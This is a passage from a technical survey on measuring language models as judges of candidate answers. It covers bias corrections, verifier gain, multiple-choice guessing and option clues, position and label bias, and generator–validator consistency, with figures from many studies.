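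Davidson and colleagues' correction works well for the evenly mixed candidates in their experiments, where it equals half of J. It is much less informative when the base rate is extreme. With 90% of the candidates correct, the lenient judge scores −2 and even a perfect judge scores only +10. The correction still shows whether following the judge's verdicts would produce fewer mistakes than ignoring them. The very lenient judge passes that test, because a low threshold is sensible when nearly all the candidates are correct and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But the correction shouldn't be read as a measure of whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

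Taking the lower of the two accuracies penalizes bias most heavily, and it can rank a guesser above a judge with real skill. The very lenient judge scores 30, compared with 50 for a coin flip. Hasan and colleagues used this measure to score 29 models on yes-or-no questions about inferences with words like "probably" and "must". Llama 3.1 8B was close to guessing, with 49% accuracy when the answer was yes and 47% when it was no. GPT-5.4-mini got 46% and 80%, so it scored slightly lower than Llama even though its average was 63%, against 48% for Llama. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% on this measure. That is good evidence that most of the models had a marked weakness on one answer, but it doesn't show that the other 20 were ignoring the logic.

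### How much filtering helps

A more practical approach is to ask how much better the accepted answers are than the original ones. Of all the candidates, the judge accepts b × TPR that are correct and (1 − b) × FPR that are incorrect. The precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct, is

precision = b × TPR / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR].

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define *verifier gain* as the precision minus the solver's accuracy, and use it to compare judges in a study of 37 models. Subtracting b and simplifying gives

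gain = b × (1 − b) × (TPR − FPR) / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR].

The gain is zero for any judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, including one that always says yes. It also depends heavily on the base rate. For the lenient judge, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3:

| Base rate | Accepted and correct | Accepted and incorrect | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 56% | 26 points |
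| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 96% | 6 points |

The judge is the same in both rows. It removes nearly two thirds of the stronger generator's errors, but only three eighths of the weaker generator's. The stronger generator's improvement looks small because it had only 10 points to gain.

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 3 for this judge in both cases. The odds go from 3:7 to 9:7 in one case and from 9:1 to 27:1 in the other. Experimenters comparing judges across generators of different strengths could report this ratio alongside the gain, though it would still change if the wrong answers were harder to spot.

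The formula also pools all the candidates, which matters if the user wants an answer to every question. Suppose a generator always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The lenient judge's precision is 75%, a gain of 25 points. But if the generator keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer, every question eventually gets an accepted answer, and half of those answers are still wrong. The user gets the 25-point gain only by leaving some questions unanswered. Lu and colleagues avoid this extreme case by assuming that the solver has some chance of producing a correct answer.

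### How biased real judges are

Researchers commonly measure yes-bias as TPR minus TNR, but this difference also changes with the difficulty of the wrong answers. In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's difference would be −1 point with unrelated wrong answers and +56 points with its own errors, even though its threshold for saying yes could be the same in both cases. Comparing several judges on the same candidate answers is therefore more informative.

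Andrade and colleagues tested multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, as judges of AI agents working on websites and desktop computers. The models judged whether each of about 1,300 attempts at a task had succeeded, based on screenshots and the agent's actions. In all 14 configurations, the judge accepted successes more reliably than it rejected failures, which the researchers call *agreement bias*. The last two columns below come from a two-step prompt, in which the judge writes down what a successful attempt should look like before it sees the agent's actions.

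| Judge | TPR | TNR | TPR − TNR | TPR, two-step | TNR, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | +62 | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | +56 | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | +39 | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | +26 | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% | 78% | +8 | 85% | 87% |

Taking the majority verdict of several samples barely helped, which makes sense if most of the samples share the same mistake. The two-step prompt helped every model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, by the formulas above, the criterion moved from −0.71 to −0.23 and d′ rose from 1.68 to 1.88, so most of the change seems to be a stricter threshold, with a smaller improvement in sensitivity. When a judge supervised an agent on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 45% to 46% with the ordinary prompt and to 54% with the two-step prompt.

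Not every model has this bias, even on simple factual questions. Davidson and colleagues asked models to confirm or reject stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 had a TPR 18 points above its TNR, while the difference was −1 for Google's largest Gemini 3 model and +14 and +22 for the smaller ones. More reasoning made the OpenAI models much more inclined to accept, with the difference for GPT 5.4 Mini rising from +18 to +49. In the smallest Gemini model, more reasoning removed the bias, mainly because the model accepted fewer correct statements. The bias also varied by subject, and GPT 5.4 leaned towards rejecting by 8 points on basketball scores from around 2013.

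Models from a single family can lean in opposite directions. In Hasan and colleagues' test, accuracy on questions whose correct answer was yes minus accuracy on questions whose correct answer was no was +84 points for Qwen3 0.6B, −57 for 4B, +28 for 8B and −39 for 14B. (The researchers had to force the 4B model to answer yes or no, which may have affected its result.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at +10 and Claude Opus 4.7 at −25. These figures measure a preference for the word "yes", which differs slightly from a tendency to accept inferences, because many questions were negated ("Is it false that…?", for example), and answering yes to those means rejecting the inference. The researchers turned off reasoning where they could.

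The share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances is weaker evidence of bias, because it depends on the base rate of incorrect answers. A judge that is wrong about 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones has no bias by the usual measure, but if 65% of the candidates are incorrect, 65% of its errors will be false acceptances. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that this share was 60–65% for its three best judges and attributed it to a bias towards accepting.

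This objection applies less to a comparison of judges on one benchmark. *UDHRBench* (2026) had models look for human rights violations in AI responses. Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-focused model Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar missed between 14 and 20 violations for every false alarm, but only about five when the prompt included worked examples.

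Other judges are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared how a model and people marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The counts imply a TPR of 85% and a TNR of 97%. The model tended to reject answers that were consistent with the law but not specific enough, while the human raters accepted them.

Yin and colleagues found a much stronger tendency to reject when they asked 19 models to write programs that check solutions, instead of judging the solutions directly. Every model's programs rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. The best overall, by GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accepted only 32% of valid solutions. In the records that the researchers analysed, 88–96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution they were given for a task, often because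 they required a format or method that the task didn't.

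## Choosing from a list: guessing, ceilings and clues in the options

A model that has to name the capital of France could write any city in the world. If it chooses between Paris, London, Lyon and Marseille, it will be right a quarter of the time by picking at random, and a third of the time if all it knows is that London is in England. With the list, the model can also assume that one of the four is right, which it can't do when it writes its own answer or judges a single candidate.

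Selection is therefore easier than giving binary verdicts. Chandak and colleagues point out that a perfect judge of single candidates could answer any multiple-choice question by checking the options until one passed. A perfect selector might not be able to give binary verdicts, because it never has to reject every option. Subtracting generation accuracy from a multiple-choice score counts all these advantages as judging ability.

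### Correcting for guessing

The usual remedy assumes that a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and picks at random among the k options on the rest. Its score p is then

p = s + (1 − s)/k,

and solving for s gives the correction for guessing:

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

With four options, correcting for guessing turns a score of 25% into 0% and a score of 70% into 60%. The corrected score runs from 0% to 100%, as generation accuracy does.

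It can be reasonable to assume that people guess at random when they don't know the answer. In *The effect of the number of distractors* (2021), students had about a 91% chance of answering correctly when a question had one distractor (a wrong option), and about an 83% chance when it had seven. Students who knew 82% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score almost the same, 91% and 84%.

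The correction fails when some distractors are more tempting than others. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test.

| What the model does when it doesn't know | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all four options | 55% | 40% |
| Rules out two options and guesses between the others | 70% | 60% |
| Always falls for the same tempting distractor | 40% | 20% |

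You can't tell from the score alone which row applies. Ruling out options is arguably a judging skill, but it is different from producing the answer, and the formula counts it as knowing the answer.

In practice, a large gap often remains after the correction. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 four-option problems in atmospheric science. Models first chose an option and then, with the options hidden, had to write a program that computed the answer. In the last two columns below, any computed answer within 20% of the reference counts as correct, so near misses can't explain the gap.

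| Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Computed | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | +30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | +38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | +20.5 |

Faulty answer keys explained part of this, but a gap of 12 to 27 points remained after the researchers removed them. Having to write a program probably explained little for the stronger models, which scored about the same with code as with prose on another set of problems. A better explanation, judging by the responses, is that the options let models answer correctly after a failed calculation, without having to recognise the right answer. Models often calculated the same wrong value in both formats, then chose the nearest option when they had a list, sometimes after noting that their value wasn't on it.

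Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, investigated when this happens, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They define *exploitation* as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k,

where A_MC is accuracy with options and A_FT is accuracy with free text. Rearranging the formula shows that E is the multiple-choice score minus what the model would get by answering freely where it can and guessing at random elsewhere. A model with 60% accuracy in free text should get 70% with four options, so if it gets 80%, E is 10 points.

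Models' multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their free-text scores when they reasoned before seeing the options and then had to reply with a single letter. Large models that could reason with the options in view did much better than they did in free text. The single-letter condition can't be used with reasoning models, because they start reasoning again when they see the options. For these models, the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which was the right answer to one question in k, so the list no longer always contained the answer to the original question. This reduced the advantage of having options. Making the distractors harder did not reliably reduce it, perhaps because a model that picks the number nearest its own result gains from any list that contains the right one.

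### Three formats on the same questions

Chandak and colleagues compared multiple choice, binary verdicts and free generation on the same questions. They used MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, and the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. For the binary verdicts, the model saw each option separately and got credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one.

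Multiple choice was far easier than free-text answers or binary verdicts. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly mastered both benchmarks in multiple choice, while even the 32-billion-parameter models wrote correct free-text answers only about 60% of the time. Accuracy on binary verdicts was close to accuracy in free text, though smaller models did worse on verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, got about 50% of the MATH problems right with binary verdicts and about 52% in free text.

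That closeness depends on the scoring rule. If a judge gives the right verdict on 95% of candidates, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten verdicts right on 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of questions. With four options, it would get them all right on 81%. Its balanced accuracy is 95% in both cases, so an experimenter who reported that number would find a large advantage for judging. An advantage of requiring every verdict to be right is that random verdicts almost never earn credit when there are ten options, so the floor is nearly the same as for free generation.

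A model can also get similar average scores on two tests while succeeding on different problems. Chandak and colleagues measured the agreement between the binary verdicts and the free-text results using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, π was only 0.43. Given the model's two scores, this means it passed both tests or failed both on about 72% of the problems, whereas two unrelated tests would agree on about half. Between multiple choice and free text, π was 0.26.

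Removing the options can also make a question unfair. "Which of the following is correct?" has no answer without the list, and other questions have several good answers, only one of which the exam lists. Chandak and colleagues checked questions by hand for these problems and kept 493 of 800 from MMLU-Pro and 126 of 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Without this check, an experimenter will underestimate generation accuracy and so exaggerate the measured gap. On the GPQA questions that passed, models still scored over 20% lower without options.

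### Clues in the options

The options can reveal the answer even to a model that isn't given the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone, then tested it the same way on questions outside its training data.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
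| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% |

Some clues are easy to see. One biology question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The right option lists six components, and the wrong ones list about three each. A question about the entropy of a gas has the answer "0", which is the only option without a unit.

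Using language models to write distractors seems to make this worse. MMLU-Pro adds distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU, and the trained model's advantage over guessing rose from 14 points on MMLU to 31 on MMLU-Pro. Attempts to remove the clues have had mixed results. TruthfulQA cut its options from four to two after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well, but Qwen3-4B still reached 83%. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older benchmark, selected partly to reduce such clues, but Qwen3-4B scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

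These results show that the clues exist, which is different from showing that a model uses them when it also has the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. When Gemma 3 27B answered the entropy question, it calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K, ignoring the odd one out. (Its calculation covered only the gas, while the question asked for the total change, including the surroundings.)

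A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show whether it relied on clues in the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models often used the same reasoning strategies with the full question as with the options alone. The paper also used GPT-5 to check the options-only reasoning for signs of whether a model had reached the right answer, and found no obvious ones.

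Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a ten-option test and, on the rest, uses clues as well as the trained Qwen3-4B did on MMLU-Pro. It would score 60 + 0.41 × 40 = 76%. Correcting for guessing lowers that only to 74%, still 14 points above the share it knows. This estimate is rough because the clues may be weaker on questions the model can't answer.

### Choosing among the model's own answers

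Most of these problems disappear when the model chooses among its own answers. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question from a model (four in their examples) and asked the same model to pick the best. The generation score is the average accuracy of an answer drawn at random from this pool, and the selection score is the accuracy of the answer the model picks.

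A model that picks from the pool at random therefore scores exactly its generation accuracy. Both scores are 100% on a question if every answer in the pool is right, and zero if every answer is wrong. The same grader marks both tasks.

The researchers tested 14 models on school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and instruction following. In 54 of 56 tests, selection was not significantly better than generation. Both exceptions were on trivia, where selection scored 3.2 points higher than generation for LLaMA-2-70B and 2.1 points higher for GPT-3.5.

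A gap of zero here means only that the model did no better than a random draw from its own answers to one question, which is a narrower meaning than in the earlier experiments.

The evidence for a true zero is also weaker than "54 of 56" suggests. A test that finds no significant advantage may have missed a small one. GPT-3.5 improved on all four tasks and GPT-4 Turbo on all three it was given, mostly by two points or less. The researchers also kept the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, fairly low at 0.7 so that every answer would be a likely one. Low temperatures tend to produce similar answers, which leave less to choose between.

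Some models also had trouble with the format. When a reply didn't name one of the candidates, the researchers gave it the score of the worst answer in the pool. This is more lenient than the zero an invalid answer would get in the generation task, but harsher than picking a candidate at random. On trivia, LLaMA-2-7B gave an invalid reply 26% of the time, and its score fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. The average change on trivia was −1.0 points across all the models, but +0.2 without LLaMA-2-7B.

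The design can detect an advantage when one exists. Two Flan models, which were trained partly to fill in missing text, gained 4 to 6 points on trivia and on the misconception questions. The gap also grew when Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, or multiplied or divided wrong mathematical answers by 100. Sharing a pool removes the difference in scale, but the gap still depends on how hard the wrong answers are to reject.

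These models are now old, and newer reasoning models can beat a more demanding baseline, majority voting. If three of four answers to a problem are 12 and the other is 16, a judge can pick 12 just by counting. If 12 is right, counting always succeeds, while a random draw succeeds 75% of the time. Experimenters should therefore compare selection with a majority vote as well as a random draw. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), reasoning models that compared summaries of solutions to mathematics problems did modestly better than majority voting. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) built on this method by training small reasoning models to select.

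### How much a perfect judge could gain

Saunders and colleagues had used a similar design, called best-of-N, in 2022. A model writes N answers to a question, a judge scores each one, and the experimenter keeps the answer with the highest score. The measured gap is the quality of the kept answers minus the average quality of all the answers.

The researchers preferred best-of-N to the accuracy of binary verdicts for two reasons. First, their models differed greatly in how often their answers contained flaws, so a judge's accuracy would depend on whether its threshold suited that rate. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. Second, best-of-N compares answers to the same question, so a judge gains nothing by recognising that a question is hard.

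For summaries, which have no simple right or wrong, they also reported a win rate. This is how often human raters preferred the kept answer to an ordinary answer by the same model. Suppose that the ordinary answer is a random member of the same pool and that a perfect judge chose the kept one. The two are the same answer 1/N of the time, which counts as half a win, and otherwise the kept answer wins. The highest possible win rate is therefore

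(1 − 1/N) × 1 + (1/N) × ½ = 1 − 1/(2N).

For N = 2 this is 75%. A judge with a win rate of 60% has therefore achieved 10 of the 25 points available above chance, although 60% may look unimpressive. (If the ordinary answer is a fresh one from outside the pool, the ceiling is N/(N + 1), or 67% for N = 2, because the fresh answer has one chance in N + 1 of being the best of them all.)

When answers are simply right or wrong, the ceiling depends on how often the pool contains both kinds. If each answer to a question has an independent chance q of being right, then a perfect judge finds a right one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Its gain over a random draw is

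1 − (1 − q)ᴺ − q.

| Chance that one answer is right | Mixed pools, N = 2 | Perfect judge's gain, N = 2 | Mixed pools, N = 4 | Perfect judge's gain, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 18% | +9 | 34% | +24 |
| 50% | 50% | +25 | 88% | +44 |
| 90% | 18% | +9 | 34% | +10 |

Two models with the same generation accuracy can have very different ceilings. If a model has an even chance of solving every question, its accuracy is 50%, and a perfect judge choosing between two of its answers can raise that to 75%. A model that always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest also has 50% accuracy, but no judge can improve it.

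This limit on what selection can gain matters for the small gaps that Jiang and colleagues found. For example, in a set of 100 questions, the pool might contain only correct answers for 60, only wrong answers for 25 and an even mix for 15. Generation accuracy would be 67.5%, and a perfect selector would get 75%. If the model picked a correct answer from 10 of the 15 mixed pools, it would get 70%. The gap of 2.5 points looks negligible, but it is a third of the possible gain. It would help if researchers reported a perfect selector's gain next to the model's actual gain, as Saunders and colleagues did for their synthetic tasks, such as addition and logic puzzles.

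Saunders and colleagues consistently found that selection beat a random draw, except on tasks that a model couldn't do at all. They trained their models to judge as well as answer, while Jiang and colleagues only prompted theirs. This difference may explain some of the disagreement. In the summaries, writing style may also have been a clue. The models had learned from summaries by many people, some of whom made more mistakes than others, so a judge might associate a certain style with flaws without finding any.

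### Historical texts and failed imitations

Style is a greater concern when the right and wrong answers have different authors. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write as people did between 1831 and 1930. One question was what a theosophical magazine of 1903 might have said about the soul after death. The researchers took answers that had scored below 0.5 out of 1 and showed each to the model that wrote it, next to the genuine historical answer. Each reasoning model chose the genuine answer between 71% and 84% of the time.

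Random guessing gives 50% here, so the corrected scores are 42% to 68%. Subtracting generation accuracy from them would make no sense, because the researchers chose questions the model had failed. Underwood and colleagues argued that multiple choice is a poor substitute for free generation on this benchmark, and their result supports this well. They also noted that it contrasts with West and colleagues' finding that models were better at generating than at understanding.

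The models may have recognised the genuine answer by its style. The researchers had separately trained a classifier to tell genuine period prose from language models' imitations. Its AUROC was 0.94, which means it would pick the genuine passage from a random pair about 94% of the time, more often than any of the reasoning models picked the true answer. Large models can notice differences in style without such training. In an informal test, Claude Opus 5 identified an imitation of a passage from an 1871 ladies' magazine partly because it described a sleeve without naming a fabric. Very short answers, such as a name or a number, offer fewer stylistic clues.

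The benchmark partly tests style, so a modern phrase is sometimes a good reason to reject an answer. But a model might reject its own successful answers for the same reason. Underwood and colleagues could check this by pairing a model's failed answer with a successful one by the same model. They could also pair the genuine answer with one of the many real passages in their benchmark that come from the wrong decade or point of view.

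## Answer position, label tokens and prompt wording

A judge can change its verdict even when the candidate answers stay the same. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) gave an early demonstration by having ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. ChatGPT preferred Vicuna's answers 2.5% of the time when they came first and 82.5% of the time when they came second. GPT-4 was more consistent, but swapping the order still changed its verdict on 37 of the 80 questions. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with a much weaker model, the order changed its verdict on only four questions, presumably because the better answer was obvious.

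### A judge that prefers the first place

Suppose a judge sees one right and one wrong answer to each question. It recognises the right one in 60% of the pairs, and in the other 40% it picks whichever comes first. Suppose also that the same model has a generation accuracy of 75%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Place of the right answer | Judging accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | 100% | +25 |
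| Always second | 60% | −15 |
| First in half of the pairs | 80% | +5 |

The problem in the top row can occur in practice. RewardBench, a widely used set of better and worse answers, lists the better answer of each pair first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, randomised the order before they tested judges on RewardBench.

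### What averaging over both orders hides

Instead of randomising, an experimenter can run every pair in both orders and average the results. If the verdict flips, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair always contributes 50%. With f for the share of pairs that flip and a for the accuracy on the rest,

average accuracy = (1 − f) × a + f/2.

This recovers the 80% in the example, but very different judges can have the same average.

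| Judge | Pairs that flip | Accuracy on stable pairs | Average over both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the first answer when unsure | 40% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Ignores the order | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The order-sensitive judge may well be more useful than the steady one. Running it twice and discarding the pairs where its verdict flips leaves only correct verdicts, whereas running the steady judge twice doesn't reveal its mistakes. Yet a rule that requires the right verdict in both orders would rank the steady judge higher. Experimenters should report the flip rate and the accuracy on stable pairs along with the average.

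If a small model gives the same verdict after the two answers are swapped, that is only weak evidence that the verdict is correct. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness. Swapping the answers flipped 31–50% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. The verdicts that didn't flip were correct only 60–69% of the time.

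The researchers also repeated 100 pairs in the same order, and no verdicts changed. Swapping the order of those pairs changed 19 to 47 verdicts, so random variation can't explain the flips. But the judges always wrote their most probable next word, so they would have given the same verdict again even when the two answers were almost tied. Some flips may come from these near-ties, where a small effect of order is enough to change the verdict.

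Many studies report a *position bias* instead of a flip rate. Position bias is how far the share of verdicts for the first position departs from 50%. Flips towards the first position cancel out flips towards the second, so a judge that flips on 40% of pairs, half in each direction, has a position bias of zero.

### Position bias in newer judges

Norman and colleagues measured position bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, in March and April 2026. It ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 12.5. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge can be consistent across repeated runs and still be biased. The median flip rate, available for 16 of the judges, rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning, so the models may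 do better in ordinary use.

Position bias seems to be shrinking. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counted a judge as biased if an irrelevant change altered more than five verdicts in 100 beyond chance. By that standard, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o had a position bias, but none of five language-model judges from 2026 did. Other irrelevant changes still affected the newer judges. Averaged over twelve tests, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, about as many as GPT-4o.

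A model's position bias varies with the task, so an experimenter can't look it up and subtract it. When GPT-4o-mini compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), 273 of its 329 order-dependent verdicts favoured the second position and 27 the first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, the same model preferred the first response most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 4 points in Norman and colleagues' test, but in *BayesJudge* it favoured the second position in 794 of 908 order-dependent verdicts and the first in one.

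### Preferences for a letter or a word

A judge that picks the first answer may be favoring the position or the label "A". Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. On 1,000 four-option questions with the right answers spread evenly across the options, LLaMA-30B chose A 35% of the time and D 16%. Moving every right answer to A raised its accuracy on the full exam from 53% to 68%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41%.

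To find the cause of the bias, the researchers measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. The standard deviation across the four letters was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the third option, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. So most of this model's bias came from the letters. Some other models still had a clear preference for certain positions without letters.

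Rotating the options so that each one appears once under each letter, then averaging the probabilities, cancels both preferences on average. This takes four runs for four options, while trying every possible order would take 24. Zheng and colleagues also proposed a cheaper method, PriDe, which assumes that

probability of a letter ∝ prior for the letter × belief in the option it labels.

PriDe estimates the prior by rotating the options on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, then divides it out of the model's answer probabilities on the rest.

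A binary verdict has the same problem with "yes" and "no". In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied it in GPT-3 with tasks such as labelling film reviews positive or negative. They measured the bias by replacing the review with "N/A", which should get 50% for each label. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and rescaled the results. A review at 60% positive gives 60/61.8 = 0.97 for positive and 40/38.2 = 1.05 for negative, so the verdict changes to negative.

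With two labels, this only moves the threshold for accepting an answer, so it can correct a yes-bias but not poor sensitivity. "N/A" may also be a poor neutral input for a judge. As *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out, when the question and the answer are both "N/A", they match, which may make the model more likely to judge the answer correct.

Examples in the prompt also create preferences. Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 three positive reviews followed by a negative one, and it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Reordering the same four examples could change its accuracy from 54% to 93%. That model is out of date, but Hasan and colleagues' results for yes-or-no questions show that strong label preferences persist in many models from 2025 and 2026.

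### Rare wordings and missing verdicts

Instead of asking for a verdict, some experimenters calculate the probability a model assigns to each candidate answer and count the most probable one as its choice. But the model's probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water, where the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model that would have written "bathtub" may give "whirlpool bath" a lower probability than "puddle". Similarly, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

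Holtzman and colleagues divided the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.2% after the question and 0.001% after the phrase, while "puddle" has a probability of 0.5% after the question and 0.01% after the phrase. The ratios are 200 and 50, so the method picks "whirlpool bath". With the largest GPT-3, this method raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on a test of common sense and from 33% to 58% on a set of science questions. It lowered accuracy from 58% to 54% on a test of choosing how a passage continues.

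A model asked for a verdict may not give one in the required form. Hasan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 7B gave no clear yes or no to 61.5% of their questions. They counted these responses as wrong, which put its accuracy at 20%, far below chance. On the questions it did answer, it was right about 52% of the time, close to chance. Excluding missing verdicts can also bias the results, because they may be more common on hard questions. Shaik and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all four judges followed the format in both orders, so their results cover 534 of the original 620 pairs.

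Comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first word of the reply avoids missing verdicts, but Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that it exaggerates position bias. Three Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12–49% of pairs, and forcing a choice on those pairs returned whichever answer came first. The measured position bias changed by 42 points, while accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so an experimenter who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the problem. They recommend reporting how often the judge begins with a verdict.

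### Judging one candidate at a time, or reasoning first

Showing the candidates separately prevents their order from affecting the judgment, though the judge may still be biased toward answering "yes" or "no". If the judge scores each candidate against a list of criteria, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria changed the top candidate on 15–41% of prompts. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least average bias, the top candidate changed on at least 21% of prompts, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average and still reorder the candidates.

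Letting the judge reason before its verdict has given mixed results. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested how consistent the same judges were, with thinking on and off, when the answer order changed or other distractions were added. Excluding answer length, which caused more trouble, thinking raised average consistency from 83–91% to 91–94%. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), asking four small models to explain themselves first increased the position bias of three and reversed that of the fourth. Those models were making economic choices that reveal risk preferences. Such choices have no right answer, so reasoning had less chance of deciding between them. Reasoning probably helps more when the judge can work out which candidate is correct.

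### Comparing log-odds instead of verdicts

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, avoid verdicts altogether. For each candidate they calculate two log-odds:

generator log-odds = log[p / (1 − p)]

validator log-odds = log[P(yes) / P(no)]

Here p is the probability that the model begins its own answer with the candidate's first token (a word or part of a word), and P(yes) is the probability that it replies "yes" when asked whether the candidate is right. The researchers calculate the Pearson correlation between the two quantities across all candidates. The correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. A constant preference for "yes" adds the same amount to every validator log-odds, so it does not change the correlation.

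The correlation measures whether a model favours the same answers when it writes and when it judges, not which of the two it does better. A model that confidently wrote and accepted "London" as the capital of France would look consistent. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 on a test of categories (such as whether a poodle is a mammal), but it fell to 0.55 among the correct candidates alone and 0.45 among the incorrect ones. "Fruit" was the model's most probable completion of "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

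Rodriguez and colleagues also trained models to be more consistent. Given pairs of candidates, their method adjusts the model until "yes" is more probable for the candidate that the generator originally preferred. On the categories, this raised the correlation to 0.94 but lowered the judge's AUROC from 97% to 93.5%. On trivia, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers that the judge accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and the generator ranked correct answers much lower than before. Training can therefore narrow the gap between generator and judge while making both worse. With Llama models, the generator got only slightly worse.

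Low correlations can also result from rare wordings. A good judge should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" when either is right, but a generator will usually write the common one. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, corrected for this by subtracting the log probability of the answer without the question, much as Holtzman and colleagues had done. Without any training, this correction raised the correlation for Gemma 2 9B from 0.32 to 0.50 on categories and from 0.16 to 0.44 on following instructions, but it lowered the correlation for a larger model on programming problems from 0.34 to 0.22.

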